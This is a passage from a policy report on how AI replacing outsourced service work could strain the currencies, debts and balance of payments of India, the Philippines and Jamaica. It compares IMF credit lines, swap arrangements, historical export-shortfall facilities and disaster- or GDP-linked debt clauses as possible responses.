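| **Government spends enough to prevent a recession, so imports do not shrink** | | | |
| Real depreciation needed | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Points added to the debt ratio | 8.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| **Trade responds a third less to the exchange rate** | | | |
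| Real depreciation needed | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Points added to the debt ratio | 6.7 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

The rupee has to fall the most and the Jamaican dollar the least under every set of assumptions. But the Philippines adds more debt than India in both variations, because a weaker peso makes nearly a third of its debt more expensive. The ranking on net loss also depends on the baseline. Measured against today's exports, a 25 percent fall costs the Philippines slightly more of its GDP than it costs India. Better data could reverse these small differences between the two countries, but Jamaica's loss would remain the smallest even with fairly large errors. Even if Jamaican call centres bought as little abroad as Indian software firms and Jamaican households cut imports no more than Indian ones, Jamaica would lose 1.4 percent of GDP.

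Preventing the recession costs more than any other choice in the table. By the fifth year, the Philippine government would have to spend an extra 2.1 percent of GDP a year to replace the income lost at home. That might be worthwhile for a year or two while workers moved to other jobs, but not indefinitely if the clients never came back.

### The IMF's scenario exercise

The IMF has considered much faster change than the stress test does. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario exercise that the IMF ran in December 2025 with a research group at the University of Virginia. About 45 or 50 people took part (the note gives both figures), including some 30 IMF staff and others from the US Federal Reserve, universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind.

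Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and be technically able to do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. The organizers took this timetable from the heads of the leading AI companies, knowing that it was much faster than economists' typical forecasts. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, public resistance and infrastructure shortages slowed adoption, while in "runaway diffusion" companies adopted AI with few restrictions. Six groups discussed the consequences, first assuming that governments kept their current policies and then that they responded.

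The participants were pessimistic about trade and capital for countries that export cheap labour. They expected services to concentrate in a few digital hubs and robots to bring manufacturing back to rich countries. They expected capital to leave less prepared countries for places with reliable electricity, clear rules and favourable taxes. They also expected lost tax revenue to hurt most in countries that use AI services without producing them, a group that includes most outsourcing exporters.

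The note also describes a risk that the stress test leaves out. Investors who expect very fast AI-driven growth could push up real interest rates worldwide before that growth arrives. If rates rose by 1 percentage point everywhere, the debt ratio after five years would be about 0.8 points higher in India and 1 point higher in the Philippines and Jamaica, even if none of these countries lost any clients. Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in current interest rates that investors expected such growth.

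The exercise collected informed opinions and did not model any country's accounts, so it gives no figures for the rupee, the peso or any country's debt. None of the outside institutions it lists is based in a country that relies on outsourcing exports. It is useful to those countries mainly because it identifies several losses that could happen at the same time, including losses of exports, capital and migrants' jobs.

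### Other published scenarios

*Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from India's government think tank NITI Aayog, takes a milder view. In its worst case, the number of people working in technology services falls from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. That would cut jobs by 20 to 25 percent, but if revenue per worker grew by 3 percent a year over the same eight years, total revenue would hardly change. NITI Aayog's worst case for jobs could therefore look like the path on which growth stops. Capital Economics' estimate is milder than that path and would leave India's service exports 4 to 19 percent below trend after ten years.

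In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published a far darker scenario, which it did not present as a forecast. In the scenario, India's service exports weaken, the rupee loses 18 percent against the dollar within four months, and the IMF begins preliminary discussions with the Indian government by early 2028 (Business Today, 2026). If each 1 percent of real depreciation closes a gap of 0.18 percent of GDP, as the IMF's figure implies, an 18 percent real depreciation would close a gap of 3.2 percent of GDP. India loses only 2.7 percent of GDP even when exposed exports fall by 60 percent over five years. A currency collapse on Citrini's scale would therefore happen only if foreign investors or Indians also moved a great deal of money out of the country at the same time.

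Some of that may already have happened on a smaller scale. In May 2026 Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, said that AI had a lot to do with the rupee's fall of more than 13 percent in two years, according to Business Today's *India's currency rate not justified by its fundamentals* (2026). He thought India's economic fundamentals did not justify the fall. The IMF also judged the rupee about 8 percent too weak in real terms in 2025–26. If investors sold because they expected AI to reduce India's exports, the rupee has already made most of the adjustment that a 25 percent fall would require. If they sold for other reasons, it could fall further.

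### Could AI reduce remittances too?

Remittances would help cushion a decline in outsourcing, since migrants often send more money home when relatives lose their jobs. That cushion would be weaker if AI also reduced demand for migrant workers. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the exercise thought migration from poorer to richer countries would probably decline as employers there needed fewer workers. In the runaway scenario, they also expected more political pressure to restrict immigration. In the slower scenario, people whose jobs had disappeared might instead move to countries that had not yet automated the same work. The note does not estimate the effect on remittances.

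Remittances should fall more slowly than outsourcing sales. They depend mainly on people who already live abroad, and a drop in new migrants reduces that number only gradually. Many Filipinos overseas are nurses, seafarers, cleaners and builders, whose work must be done in person. India's remittances may be more exposed, because more than a quarter of them come from the United States, where many Indian migrants work in software. An American company that replaced programmers with AI could reduce both India's exports and the money Indian migrants send home.

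A dollar of lost remittances also does more damage than a dollar of lost outsourcing sales, because outsourcing firms spend some of their revenue on software licences and payments to foreign shareholders, and families receiving remittances have no such expenses. The table applies a 10 percent fall in remittances and subtracts from the loss only the imports that families would give up. It uses bank remittances for the Philippines, net transfers for India and approximately $3.4 billion for Jamaica.

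| | Net foreign-exchange loss from a 10% fall in remittances | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| India | $10.8 billion | 0.3% |
| Philippines | $2.7 billion | 0.5% |
| Jamaica | $0.2 billion | 1.0% |

For the Philippines, this does as much damage as a 14 percent fall in outsourcing exports. For Jamaica, it does more damage than a 25 percent fall in exposed exports, even when that fall is measured against continued growth. A Jamaican finance minister should therefore worry at least as much about the jobs of Jamaicans in New York and London as about call centres in Montego Bay.

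### What the stress test leaves out

The largest omission is a sudden stop, in which foreigners abruptly stop lending to a country or investing in it. Foreigners' claims on India came to 37.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2025, according to the IMF. If they withdrew 5 percent of that, India would lose foreign currency worth 1.9 percent of GDP, slightly more than it would lose in a year after a 25 percent fall in exports. The withdrawal could happen within weeks. Much of the money is in factories and offices that are hard to sell quickly, which makes a withdrawal on that scale less likely.

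Politics could make the losses larger or smaller. The Philippines elects a new president in 2028 and India must hold a general election by 2029, both within the test's five-year period. Governments facing angry, unemployed graduates might subsidize fuel, which would keep imports high, or ration dollars, as Nigeria did. They might also finally pass reforms that help other exporters.

AI could increase some of those other exports. In July 2026 the consulting firm Kearney warned that AI threatened the Philippine outsourcing industry, and analysts urged the country to develop other industries, according to *Philippines urged to diversify economic base as AI threatens BPOs* (Ramirez, 2026). Electronics is an obvious candidate because AI data centres need chips and other components. But if the Philippines kept 40 cents of each dollar of electronics exports after paying for imported parts, it would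 need to sell about $20 billion more to make up for a 25 percent fall in outsourcing. That is nearly a third of the $63.4 billion in total goods exports that the central bank recorded for 2025. The new jobs would also go to different people in different places.

Cheaper imports could help sooner. The Philippines spent $38.2 billion on foreign services in 2025. If AI halved the price of a fifth of those services and Filipinos bought no more of them, the country would save $3.8 billion a year, nearly half of the net loss in the worked example. But freight, insurance and foreign holidays make up much of that spending, and AI is unlikely to make them much cheaper within five years.

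## Emergency credit lines and how well they fit a lasting export loss

In the stress test, a 25 percent fall in exposed service exports costs the Philippines $8.1 billion a year and India about $71 billion. Both governments could arrange official loans before any loss begins. But most of these loans suit a temporary shortfall, because lenders expect repayment within a few years, and in some cases within months.

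### The IMF's precautionary lines

A precautionary credit line works like an overdraft. The IMF approves an amount, the country pays a yearly fee, and it borrows only if a shock arrives. The amount depends partly on the country's quota, the sum it has subscribed to the IMF, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The terms below come from three IMF documents, *The Flexible Credit Line (FCL)*, *The Precautionary and Liquidity Line (PLL)* and *The 2025 Review of the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025).

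| | Flexible Credit Line | Precautionary and Liquidity Line | Short-term Liquidity Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Countries with very strong policies and a long record of them | Countries with sound policies and some remaining weaknesses | Same as the Flexible Credit Line |
| Largest size | No limit; so far 160 to 1,300% of quota | 600% of quota | 200% of quota |
| Problems it covers | Any shortage of foreign currency | Any shortage of foreign currency | Short, moderate capital outflows |
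| Duration | 1 or 2 years | 6 months, or 1 to 2 years | 1 year |
| Commitment fee | 0.15% a year on the first 200% of quota, 0.30% up to 600%, 0.60% above | Same as the Flexible Credit Line | 0.08% |
| Conditions after approval | None, but a review before the second year | Policy targets, with reviews every six months on longer lines | None |
| Time to repay | 3¼ to 5 years | 3¼ to 5 years | 12 months |
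| Users | Mexico, Chile, Morocco, Costa Rica | None in December 2025 | None; closes in April 2027 |

Mexico has renewed its IMF Flexible Credit Line since 2009 without drawing on it. The current one is worth $24 billion, according to Reuters' *IMF approves fresh, smaller $24 billion credit line for Mexico* (2025). Chile's line, which the IMF approved in August 2026, is worth $11.8 billion, or 500 percent of its quota (IMF's *Request for an Arrangement Under the Flexible Credit Line* (2026)). Only Colombia has drawn on such a line. It borrowed $5.4 billion of the $17.2 billion available in 2020, during the pandemic, according to Banco de la República's *Flexible Credit Line by the International Monetary Fund*.

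In 2023 the IMF approved the middle option, a two-year Precautionary and Liquidity Line, for Jamaica. It was worth $968 million, or 190 percent of quota, and was meant to protect against risks such as expensive commodities and a global slowdown. Only Chile has taken the Short-term Liquidity Line. It did so in May 2022 and cancelled it three months later in favour of a much larger Flexible Credit Line.

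### How much of the loss a line would cover

The table applies these limits to the three countries in the stress test. It uses the IMF's June 2026 exchange rate and takes Chile's 500 percent as a plausible size for a Flexible Credit Line.

| | India | Philippines | Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF quota | $17.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Short-term Liquidity Line (200%) | $35.6 billion | $5.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
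| Flexible Credit Line at Chile's size (500%) | $88.9 billion | $13.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Precautionary and Liquidity Line (600%) | $106.7 billion | $16.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Yearly net loss after a 25% fall in exposed exports | $71 billion | $8.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Years of loss that 500% of quota would cover | 1.3 | 1.7 | about 15 |

A credit line as large as Chile's would run out in less than two years for India and the Philippines. India's would also be twice as large as all the IMF's outstanding Flexible Credit Lines in December 2025, which totaled $44.8 billion.

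IMF economists sized the short-term line for temporary capital outflows. They found that countries that might qualify had suffered a bout of net portfolio outflows about every five quarters since the end of 2020. The median bout lasted two quarters and totaled 166 percent of quota. In a lasting export loss, the Philippines would lose about 290 percent of its quota every year, and India about 400 percent.

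A credit line is at least cheap to hold. The Philippines would pay about $33 million a year for a $13.9 billion line. Adding that much to its reserves by selling bonds would cost $139 million a year if the bonds paid 1 percentage point more than the reserves earned. Drawing on the line costs more than holding it, because the IMF charges 0.5 percent on each withdrawal, interest at a market rate plus 0.6 percentage points, and another 2 points on borrowing above 300 percent of the country's quota.

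### Qualifying, and staying qualified

The criteria for a Flexible Credit Line include a sustainable external position, sound public finances, low inflation, and reliable data. India has large reserves and low foreign debt, but its government is heavily indebted, and in 2025 IMF staff gave its national accounts a C, the second-lowest grade. The Philippines has a growing current account deficit and inflation of about 6 percent. The IMF weighs the criteria together, so neither country is plainly ineligible, but both would have had a better case in 2024.

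A Precautionary and Liquidity Line allows more weaknesses. It requires strong performance in three of five policy areas, but it excludes countries that need a large macroeconomic or structural adjustment, unless they have credibly started one. A country that has just permanently lost a quarter of its main service export needs such an adjustment. It would therefore have to apply while its exports still looked healthy, and it could fail the next review once they fell.

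Colombia has already lost a credit line this way. Its government's deficit grew, the IMF did not complete the review needed to keep an $8.1 billion line open, and Colombia cancelled the line in 2025. Mexico's line, at 200 percent of its IMF quota, is more durable because since 2023 the IMF has not expected countries to plan an exit from Flexible Credit Lines of that size or smaller. A line of 200 percent of quota for the Philippines would be $5.5 billion, or eight months of the export loss.

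Governments also worry that borrowing from the IMF will look like admitting failure. The IMF thinks this stigma is weaker for credit lines that carry no conditions after approval, but acknowledges that it persists for large emerging economies with ample reserves and for countries with complicated histories of borrowing. India fits both descriptions, and the Philippines fits the second. Many Asians still associate the IMF with the spending cuts of the 1997–98 crisis, and no Asian government has taken a Flexible Credit Line. Requesting one because of AI might also alarm investors who had not yet considered the risk to call centres.

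Since 2023 the IMF has been able to offer Short-term Liquidity Lines to several countries at once, so that no single applicant stands out. The outsourcing countries could have asked for a joint offer, but the facility closes on 14 April 2027, and its 12-month repayment period would be a poor fit for a lasting loss of exports.

### Loans agreed after trouble starts

Most countries go to the IMF once they are short of dollars. They then negotiate a programme, and the IMF pays out the loan in stages as the government meets agreed targets. A Stand-By Arrangement usually lasts one to three years, and the borrower repays each instalment within five years of receiving it. An Extended Fund Facility programme lasts up to four years, requires deeper reforms, and allows 4½ to 10 years for repayment. In December 2025 the IMF had committed $71.0 billion to Extended Fund Facility programmes and only $0.2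 billion to Stand-By Arrangements, which suggests that most of the borrowers had long-lasting problems.

This route can be slow. The IMF approved a $3 billion programme for Egypt in December 2022 but did not enlarge it to $8 billion until March 2024, when the country was severely short of foreign currency (TradeArabia, 2026).

A longer repayment period matters a lot if the lost income does not return. Suppose the Philippines borrowed $13.9 billion at once and spent it on imports.

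| Terms | Repayment of principal | Yearly repayment plus the $8.1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible Credit Line | $6.9 billion a year in years 4 and 5 | $15.0 billion |
| Extended Fund Facility | $2.3 billion a year in years 5 to 10 | $10.4 billion |

The Resilience and Sustainability Facility, which the IMF created in 2022, makes 20-year loans with no repayments for the first ten and a half years. It is meant for long-term structural challenges, and about three-quarters of IMF members are eligible, according to CEEW, an Indian think tank. The IMF has so far used it only for climate change and pandemic preparedness, so its board would have to add AI to the list, though losing a main export to a new technology would seem to fit the facility's purpose. A borrower must also have another IMF programme running, and no loan can exceed about $1.4 billion, which is two months of the Philippine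 loss. The facility also lacks firm American support. In December 2025 the United States abstained on a review of Côte d'Ivoire's loan from the facility while approving the country's main programme, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Quarterly Report to Congress on International Monetary Fund Lending*.

### Development banks and Asian swap lines

The World Bank lets governments arrange a loan and postpone taking the money, usually for up to three years, with an option to renew. In September 2026, 52 countries had one of these "deferred drawdown options", according to the Center for Global Development's *IFI Emergency Finance* (2026). The Philippines has used them for typhoons since 2011, typically for $500 million. Natural disasters trigger many of them, but a general version is available to governments whose economic policies remain adequate, so it could cover lost exports. These loans count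 against the total the World Bank will lend a country, so a government with $500 million on standby can borrow that much less from the bank for schools or roads.

The Asian Development Bank lends to governments that want to spend more in a slump. In April 2020, after the pandemic began, it lent India and the Philippines $1.5 billion each. It also makes policy loans that a borrower can arrange as a precaution and leave undrawn. Loans of about $1.5 billion would replace some lost tax revenue but would barely affect the exchange rate.

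Central bank swaps are much larger. Under the Chiang Mai Initiative, a $240 billion pool of the Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea, the Philippines can exchange pesos for up to $22.8 billion. Without an IMF programme, it can draw only 40 percent of that, about $9.1 billion, and must reverse the exchange within two years. A collapse in outsourcing would hurt few members as badly as the Philippines, so the others could afford to lend, whereas the pool could run short if every member needed money at once. However, no member has ever drawn on it.

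India has a $75 billion swap line with Japan, which the two governments renewed in February 2025 for three years. The line would cover about one year of India's loss. India can also ask for up to $18 billion from a fund it shares with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, but most of that is available only alongside an IMF programme. Like India's 2026 deposit scheme, a swap would supply dollars that India must later repay.

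### Lending against export shortfalls

The IMF once had a facility for falling exports, the Compensatory Financing Facility, which it set up in 1963 for countries that sold raw materials and had lost income through no fault of their own. A country could at first borrow up to a quarter of its quota, and by 1979 up to all of it. The IMF attached few conditions because governments had little control over the world prices of exports such as coffee. From 1979, countries could also count lost tourism income and workers' remittances.

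Economists at the IMF calculated the shortfall by comparing one year's exports with a five-year average:

shortfall = average exports over five years, centred on the bad year − exports in the bad year

The average was geometric, the fifth root of the five years' figures multiplied together. The bad year was in the middle, so the figures for the last two years had to be forecast.

Europe ran a similar scheme, STABEX, from 1975 to 2000 for its former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It mainly covered exports to Europe of listed farm products such as coffee, cocoa and groundnuts, with each product assessed separately. Officials measured losses only against past earnings, comparing a year's earnings from a crop with the average of the previous four years. A 1989 treaty changed the reference period to six years, excluding the best and the worst.

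The two formulas give very different results for a lasting loss. Suppose the example country's exposed exports drop from $40 billion to $30 billion and stay there. The table shows the shortfall under each formula, ignoring the limits on payments.

| Year after the fall | IMF formula, correct forecasts | IMF formula, forecasters keep expecting full recovery | STABEX formula, four-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
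| 1 | $3.7 billion | $7.8 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 2 | $1.8 billion | $5.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 3 | 0 | $3.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 4 | 0 | $3.7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | 0 | $3.7 billion | 0 |

Under its method, the IMF lends little against a permanent export loss if its forecasts are accurate, as its founders intended. If the forecasts are too optimistic, it keeps lending for years to a country whose income will not recover. The STABEX method needs no forecast, and its payments shrink as years of lower earnings pull down the past average against which it measures losses.

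Neither scheme worked well enough to last. Many governments used the IMF's facility in the early 1980s, when commodity prices slumped and the Latin American debt crisis began. IMF directors feared that countries were using it to avoid the conditions on ordinary loans, so from 1983 they tightened access and expected larger borrowers to cooperate on policy, which often meant accepting a full programme. Demand then fell, since a government that had to accept a programme anyway gained little by applying for a second loan.

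Economists disagreed about how much the loans had helped. J. Michael Finger and Dean DeRosa concluded in 1980 that the loans had not made export income steadier, while Manmohan Kumar of the IMF found in 1989 that they had helped most of the countries that used them. Another IMF study, *How Persistent Are Shocks to World Commodity Prices?* (Cashin, Liang and McDermott, 2000), pointed to a more basic problem. Shocks to many commodity prices took years to fade, so a five-year loan was too short even for coffee exporters.

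The IMF abolished the facility in 2009, citing low demand and the difficulty of judging what kind of need a country had and how long it would last. This would be even harder to judge for a country losing call-centre exports, because clients rarely announce whether they will come back.

STABEX gave most of its money as grants or interest-free loans, and from 1990 only as grants, so it did not leave poor countries with heavy debts. But its budget was fixed, and when coffee and cocoa prices fell in 1980 and 1981, officials could pay only about half of the valid claims in the first year and less than half in the second. Payments often arrived more than a year late, sometimes after prices had recovered. The scheme also favoured raw crops over processed ones, so a country that started making chocolate could lose its cover. Europe dropped it in the Cotonou Agreement of 2000.

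### Borrowing against income that will not return

As with the example country's debt, borrowing to replace export income that is permanently lost only postpones the adjustment and adds interest. Easier credit could make things worse if it let ministers delay unpopular decisions for longer.

Emergency credit did not prevent India's 1991 currency crisis. In January India borrowed about $1.8 billion from the IMF, more than half of it from the compensatory facility, because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made oil expensive. But India also had large budget deficits and a fixed exchange rate that was too high, and by June its reserves covered only two or three weeks of imports. It devalued the rupee by nearly a fifth in July and later accepted a much stricter programme.

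Pattillo (2026), in *A Shift Toward Net Repayment*, finds that many low-income countries have borrowed from the IMF in long, repeated stretches instead of borrowing once and repaying. This suggests that a small exporter without a new source of income could go on borrowing for decades. The past loans were not necessarily a mistake, since some of the countries had few other lenders.

Defenders of credit lines reply that a country with one may never have to borrow from the IMF. If foreigners suddenly withdrew 5 percent of their claims on India, as in the previous section, a line of Chile's size would cover the whole $74 billion. Because investors know this, they have less reason to withdraw their money. The country would still have to adjust to lower exports, but over several years instead of within weeks.

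This is a good argument for insuring against panic, but there is little evidence that credit lines prevent it. The IMF compared Chile with a weighted mix of similar countries and found that Chile's borrowing costs were 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points lower after it took the short-term line in 2022. The comparison covers only one country for a few weeks, and the copper price may have affected the result. Colombia's experience is more encouraging, since it got through the oil crash of 2014–16 without using its IMF line. But Colombia also had modest debts and cut its imports, so the line may have contributed little.

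The case for an emergency credit line is strongest for Jamaica, where a loss of refinancing is a greater risk than lost exports. A line of $2.6 billion could cover two and a half years of refinancing if panicked lenders refused to renew their loans. For India and the Philippines, a line could slow an excessive fall in the currency, but it should not be used to prevent the 8 to 10 percent real depreciation that the export loss would require.

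### A loan that changes when the loss proves permanent

A better facility would lend whether or not the loss was expected to last. The IMF tried something close to this in 1993, when it set up the Systemic Transformation Facility for former communist countries whose old trading arrangements had collapsed and which faced permanently higher prices for imported energy. About 20 countries borrowed quickly on fairly easy conditions, had up to ten years to repay, and were supposed to move on to ordinary programmes. The IMF closed the facility in 1995. It also ran a facility for a technological shock, the computer date change of 2000, and closed it when the feared disruption did not occur.

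A facility for lost service exports could work in three stages:

1. While exports are still growing, the country pays for a credit line and publishes its exposed exports every quarter.
2. If these exports fall 10 percent below their average for the previous four years, the country may draw at once, for any cause. Nobody has to prove that AI was responsible.
3. If exports have not recovered after two years, the loan automatically becomes a 20-year loan, and new lending shrinks each year while the government carries out an agreed plan. If exports do recover, the country repays within five years.

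If the facility lent the Philippines three-quarters of its $8.1 billion annual loss in the first year, half in the second and a quarter in the third, the loans would total $12.2 billion, or about 440 percent of quota. In the first year the peso would need to fall only about 2 percent in real terms to cover the rest, instead of nearly 8 percent without the loans. The country would repay nothing for ten years, then $1.2 billion a year for the next ten. It would take on foreign debt worth 2.5 percent of GDP, which would be worthwhile only if the three years gave other exporters and laid-off workers time to adjust.

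The sketched credit line, like any with a formula based on past exports, would pay nothing if India's exposed exports stopped growing but did not fall, because they would never drop below their recent average. Yet in the stress test, five years without growth cost India 1.2 percent of GDP compared with the path it was on. A trigger based on a forecast trend would cover this loss, but it would revive the disputes over forecasts that troubled the compensatory facility. The credit line would also be of little use if clients had switched to AI and the country had no other exports to expand. In that case, only grants or lower debt payments would help.

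### What the IMF and World Bank have said about AI

Neither the IMF nor the World Bank has a facility for countries that lose exports to AI, though officials at both have warned about the technology in general terms. In August 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said the risk of falling behind on AI was greatest in developing economies (Xinhua, *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies*, 2026). In October she urged rich and poor countries to cut their debts faster while they coped with the AI boom and the shocks from wars (ABC News, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*, 2026), which is useful advice for India but does not provide any financing.

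The IMF's steering committee, which met in Bangkok that month, called for more support for countries with short-term financing problems caused by war and expensive energy. Lawder (2026), in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*, reports that the committee's statement also mentioned risks from "advanced intelligence technologies", its term for AI, alongside their benefits to trade and investment.

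In the IMF's scenario exercise, Barhoumi and colleagues recommend that governments tax profits more effectively, separate social protection from employment and watch for AI risks in the financial system. They also suggest that the IMF's reviews of the world economy treat AI as a shock that could hit countries unequally. They do not propose a new loan or a change to an existing one.

The IMF justified Chile's new credit line partly by the risk of a disorderly market correction if investors lose faith in productivity gains from AI. The Philippines would need insurance against a different risk, that AI works well enough to replace its exports.

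The IMF tentatively plans to review all its precautionary lending in 2028, which would be a good time to discuss lost service exports. But creating a special facility takes 85 percent of the votes on its board, so the United States, with about 16.5 percent, can block one. A 2017 proposal for a new short-term line had broad support but fell short of that majority. The Philippines and India would do better to negotiate with their existing lenders while their exports are still growing.

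## Debt contracts and insurance that respond when exports fall

Instead of taking an emergency loan that adds to what it owes, a government can write relief into its debts in advance, so that payments are reduced or postponed when a stated event happens. Economists call this state-contingent debt. Grenada and Barbados have bonds that let them postpone payments after a disaster, while Argentina, Ukraine and Sri Lanka promised investors more money if their economies did well. In January 2026 Ethiopia agreed to a bond that would have cost it less if its goods exports were weaker than expected, but other creditors rejected the deal.

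### Pauses after disasters

Grenada put a hurricane clause into a bond in 2015, after storm damage had led to two debt restructurings in a decade. The clause lets Grenada postpone payments when CCRIF, a regional disaster insurance fund, pays it for losses above $15 million, according to Climate Home News' *In a world first, Grenada activates debt pause after Hurricane Beryl destruction*. Hurricane Beryl struck on 1 July 2024, and the fund paid out $44 million. Grenada then postponed two bond payments worth just over $12.5 million and added the amount to the principal it must repay by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

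Grenada's clause covered only hurricanes, so it did not apply when the pandemic stopped tourism in 2020. Grenada asked its bondholders for an eight-month suspension and did not get it, according to United Nations University's *Fitch's recent revision signals notable shift*. Economists call this mismatch between a country's losses and the contract's trigger basis risk.

Barbados chose a wider trigger for the $500 million bond it sold in June 2025 at 8 percent interest. It may postpone payments for up to two years after an insured disaster or a serious pandemic, unless holders of half the bond block this (Parliament of Barbados, 2025). MNI's *Barbados* found no sign that investors demanded a higher yield because of the clause. A week after the sale, the bond yielded 7.93 percent, against 7.94 percent for a longer bond from the better-rated Bahamas. This single comparison is weak evidence, but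 it suggests that a limited right to postpone payments adds little to borrowing costs.

Official lenders have adopted these clauses faster than bond investors. The World Bank (2024) lets small, vulnerable states postpone payments for up to two years, and its clauses now cover all natural disasters and health emergencies. By April 2026, 22 of the 45 eligible countries had signed up and one had used the clause, according to Fergusson (2026), in *16th V20 Ministerial Dialogue Transcript*. UK Export Finance's *Climate Resilient Debt Clauses* describes the first such clause from an export credit agency. In July 2025 several governments and five development banks promised, as the Debt Pause Clause Alliance, to use the clauses more widely. Deutsche Bank is the only private bank in the alliance, according to *Debt clauses mini brief*.

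Two proposals from April 2026 go beyond natural disasters. The Bondholder Working Group, which includes the fund managers Amundi and T. Rowe Price, wrote a "pause clause" for future bonds (Khaleej Times, *Bond investors propose crisis 'pause clauses' for emerging countries*, 2026). *Better Debt Shock Absorbers for Poor Countries* (Lee, Rojas-Suarez and colleagues, Center for Global Development, 2026) proposes a trigger that depends on the size of a shock, not its cause.

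| Clause | Status | Trigger | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada's 2015 bond | In use | Insurance payout after a hurricane | Two half-yearly payments after Beryl |
| Barbados's 2025 bond | In use | Insured disaster or pandemic | Two years |
| World Bank loans | In use | Natural disaster or health emergency | Two years |
| Bondholder Working Group | Proposal | National emergency or request for emergency IMF money, if at least 60% of other foreign creditors give similar relief | One year |
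| Lee and colleagues | Proposal | Low reserves, heavy debt payments and a shrinking economy, in a country not yet in debt distress | About one year |

### Why a slow loss would not trigger a pause

Suppose Philippine outsourcing exports fall by 25 percent in equal steps over five years. In the worst year they would fall by about 6 percent, so a clause that required a 10 percent drop in one year would never apply. The government would also struggle to name a date when the emergency began. In the stress test, GDP ends up 3.5 percent lower than it would have been, which takes about 0.7 points a year off growth. An economy growing by 2.4 percent would still grow, so it would not meet the last of Lee and colleagues' conditions.

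A pause would also be the wrong kind of relief. Lenders usually design pauses to avoid any loss, so the borrower pays interest on whatever it postpones. A government that postponed $550 million for a year at 5.5 percent would owe $580 million. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their clause helps less in a long shock and that a country may then need other forms of debt relief. A pause suits Jamaica better, because Jamaica's main risk is that lenders will refuse to refinance its debt.

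### Debt that follows GDP

Argentina attached GDP-linked warrants to the bonds it gave creditors after its 2001 default. The warrants repay no principal. They pay only for years in which real GDP is above a fixed baseline and grows faster than that baseline. Holders then receive 3.8 percent of the GDP above the baseline, up to a lifetime limit of 48 cents per unit.

The warrants led to a long dispute after Argentina changed the base year of its GDP statistics. Investors sued in London over the payment for 2013, and the courts ordered Argentina to pay €1.3 billion. The judges relied on the contract's wording, not on any finding that Argentina had miscalculated GDP in bad faith, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case*. BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reported that Britain's Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in October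 2024. A bond tied to service exports could lead to a similar dispute over changes in statistics, since countries are due to adopt a new edition of the IMF's balance-of-payments manual around 2030.

The GDP-linked warrants Ukraine issued in its 2015 debt restructuring entitled holders to 15 percent of the value of any growth between 3 and 4 percent and 40 percent of the value of growth above that, once GDP had passed $125.4 billion. Payments were capped at 1 percent of GDP only until 2025. With a GDP of $200 billion, growth of 7 percent would have cost Ukraine $2.7 billion without the cap. The formula also counted recovery from a slump as growth. The economy shrank by more than a quarter in 2022, after Russia's invasion, and its rebound in 2023 triggered a payment due in 2025, which Ukraine did not make. In December 2025 investors exchanged warrants with a face value of $2.6 billion for new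 bonds of about $3.5 billion. *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Finance, estimates that the old contracts could have cost $6–20 billion by 2041.

Payments on the bonds Sri Lanka issued in December 2024 can rise or fall depending on its average GDP in dollars in 2025–27 and its real growth since 2024. According to de Mel, Rajakulendran and Wickramaarachchi (2025), in *Debt Update*, creditors lose 32.9 percent of the present value of their claims in the best of six cases and 45.4 percent in the worst. The three expected the best case if growth stayed above 3 percent. The adjustment happens only once, so payments would not fall if AI began to replace an export industry in 2029. The IMF warned in a paper that after 2028 Sri Lanka would keep making the higher payments even if its economy then weakened, according to Daily FT's *IMF flags Sri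 Lanka macro-bond risks* (2025).

Investors have demanded high returns for taking on GDP risk. *The Premia on State-Contingent Sovereign Debt Instruments* (Igan, Kim and Levy, 2022) estimated what GDP warrants should be worth by simulating growth, inflation and exchange rates, then compared the results with market prices. After allowing for default and for the difficulty of trading the warrants, it found that investors had demanded an extra return averaging 12.5 percentage points a year in Argentina, 6.65 in Ukraine and 4.25 in Greece over the first five years. The premium did not decline steadily as investors got used to the warrants. But all three countries had just restructured their debts, so a government in good standing might pay less.

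GDP is a poor trigger for contracts meant to respond to lost service exports. Moody's and S&P disagreed by 1.2 percentage points about Philippine growth in 2026, more than the 0.7 points a year that a 25 percent fall in those exports would take off growth.

### Oil options and an export-linked bond

Mexico insures part of its oil income in most years by buying put options, which pay the difference if the oil price falls below an agreed level. For 2015 it paid roughly $770 million to insure 228 million barrels at about $76 a barrel. Its oil sold for about $28 less than that on average, and the options paid some $6.4 billion. For 2016 the highest price Mexico insured was $49, and the options cost more than $1 billion. Such options give a government about a year to adjust, because the next year's insurance is based on the lower price. The banks that sell them can protect themselves by trading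 oil futures, but no comparable market exists for call-centre hours.

In January 2026, Ethiopia agreed with a bondholder committee to tie debt payments to its exports. Under the terms in the Ministry of Finance's *Statement by the Republic of Ethiopia on agreement with bondholder committee* (2026), the country would have replaced a defaulted $1 billion bond with one of $850 million, whose last payment was $150 million. That payment would have dropped to $100 million if goods exports over two fiscal years came in below $14.25 billion (95 percent of the IMF's $15 billion projection), and to $50 million if they came in below $12.75 billion (85 percent). If exports beat the projection, investors would have received 2.5 percent of the excess each year, up to $35 million, provided Ethiopia's reserves were high enough.

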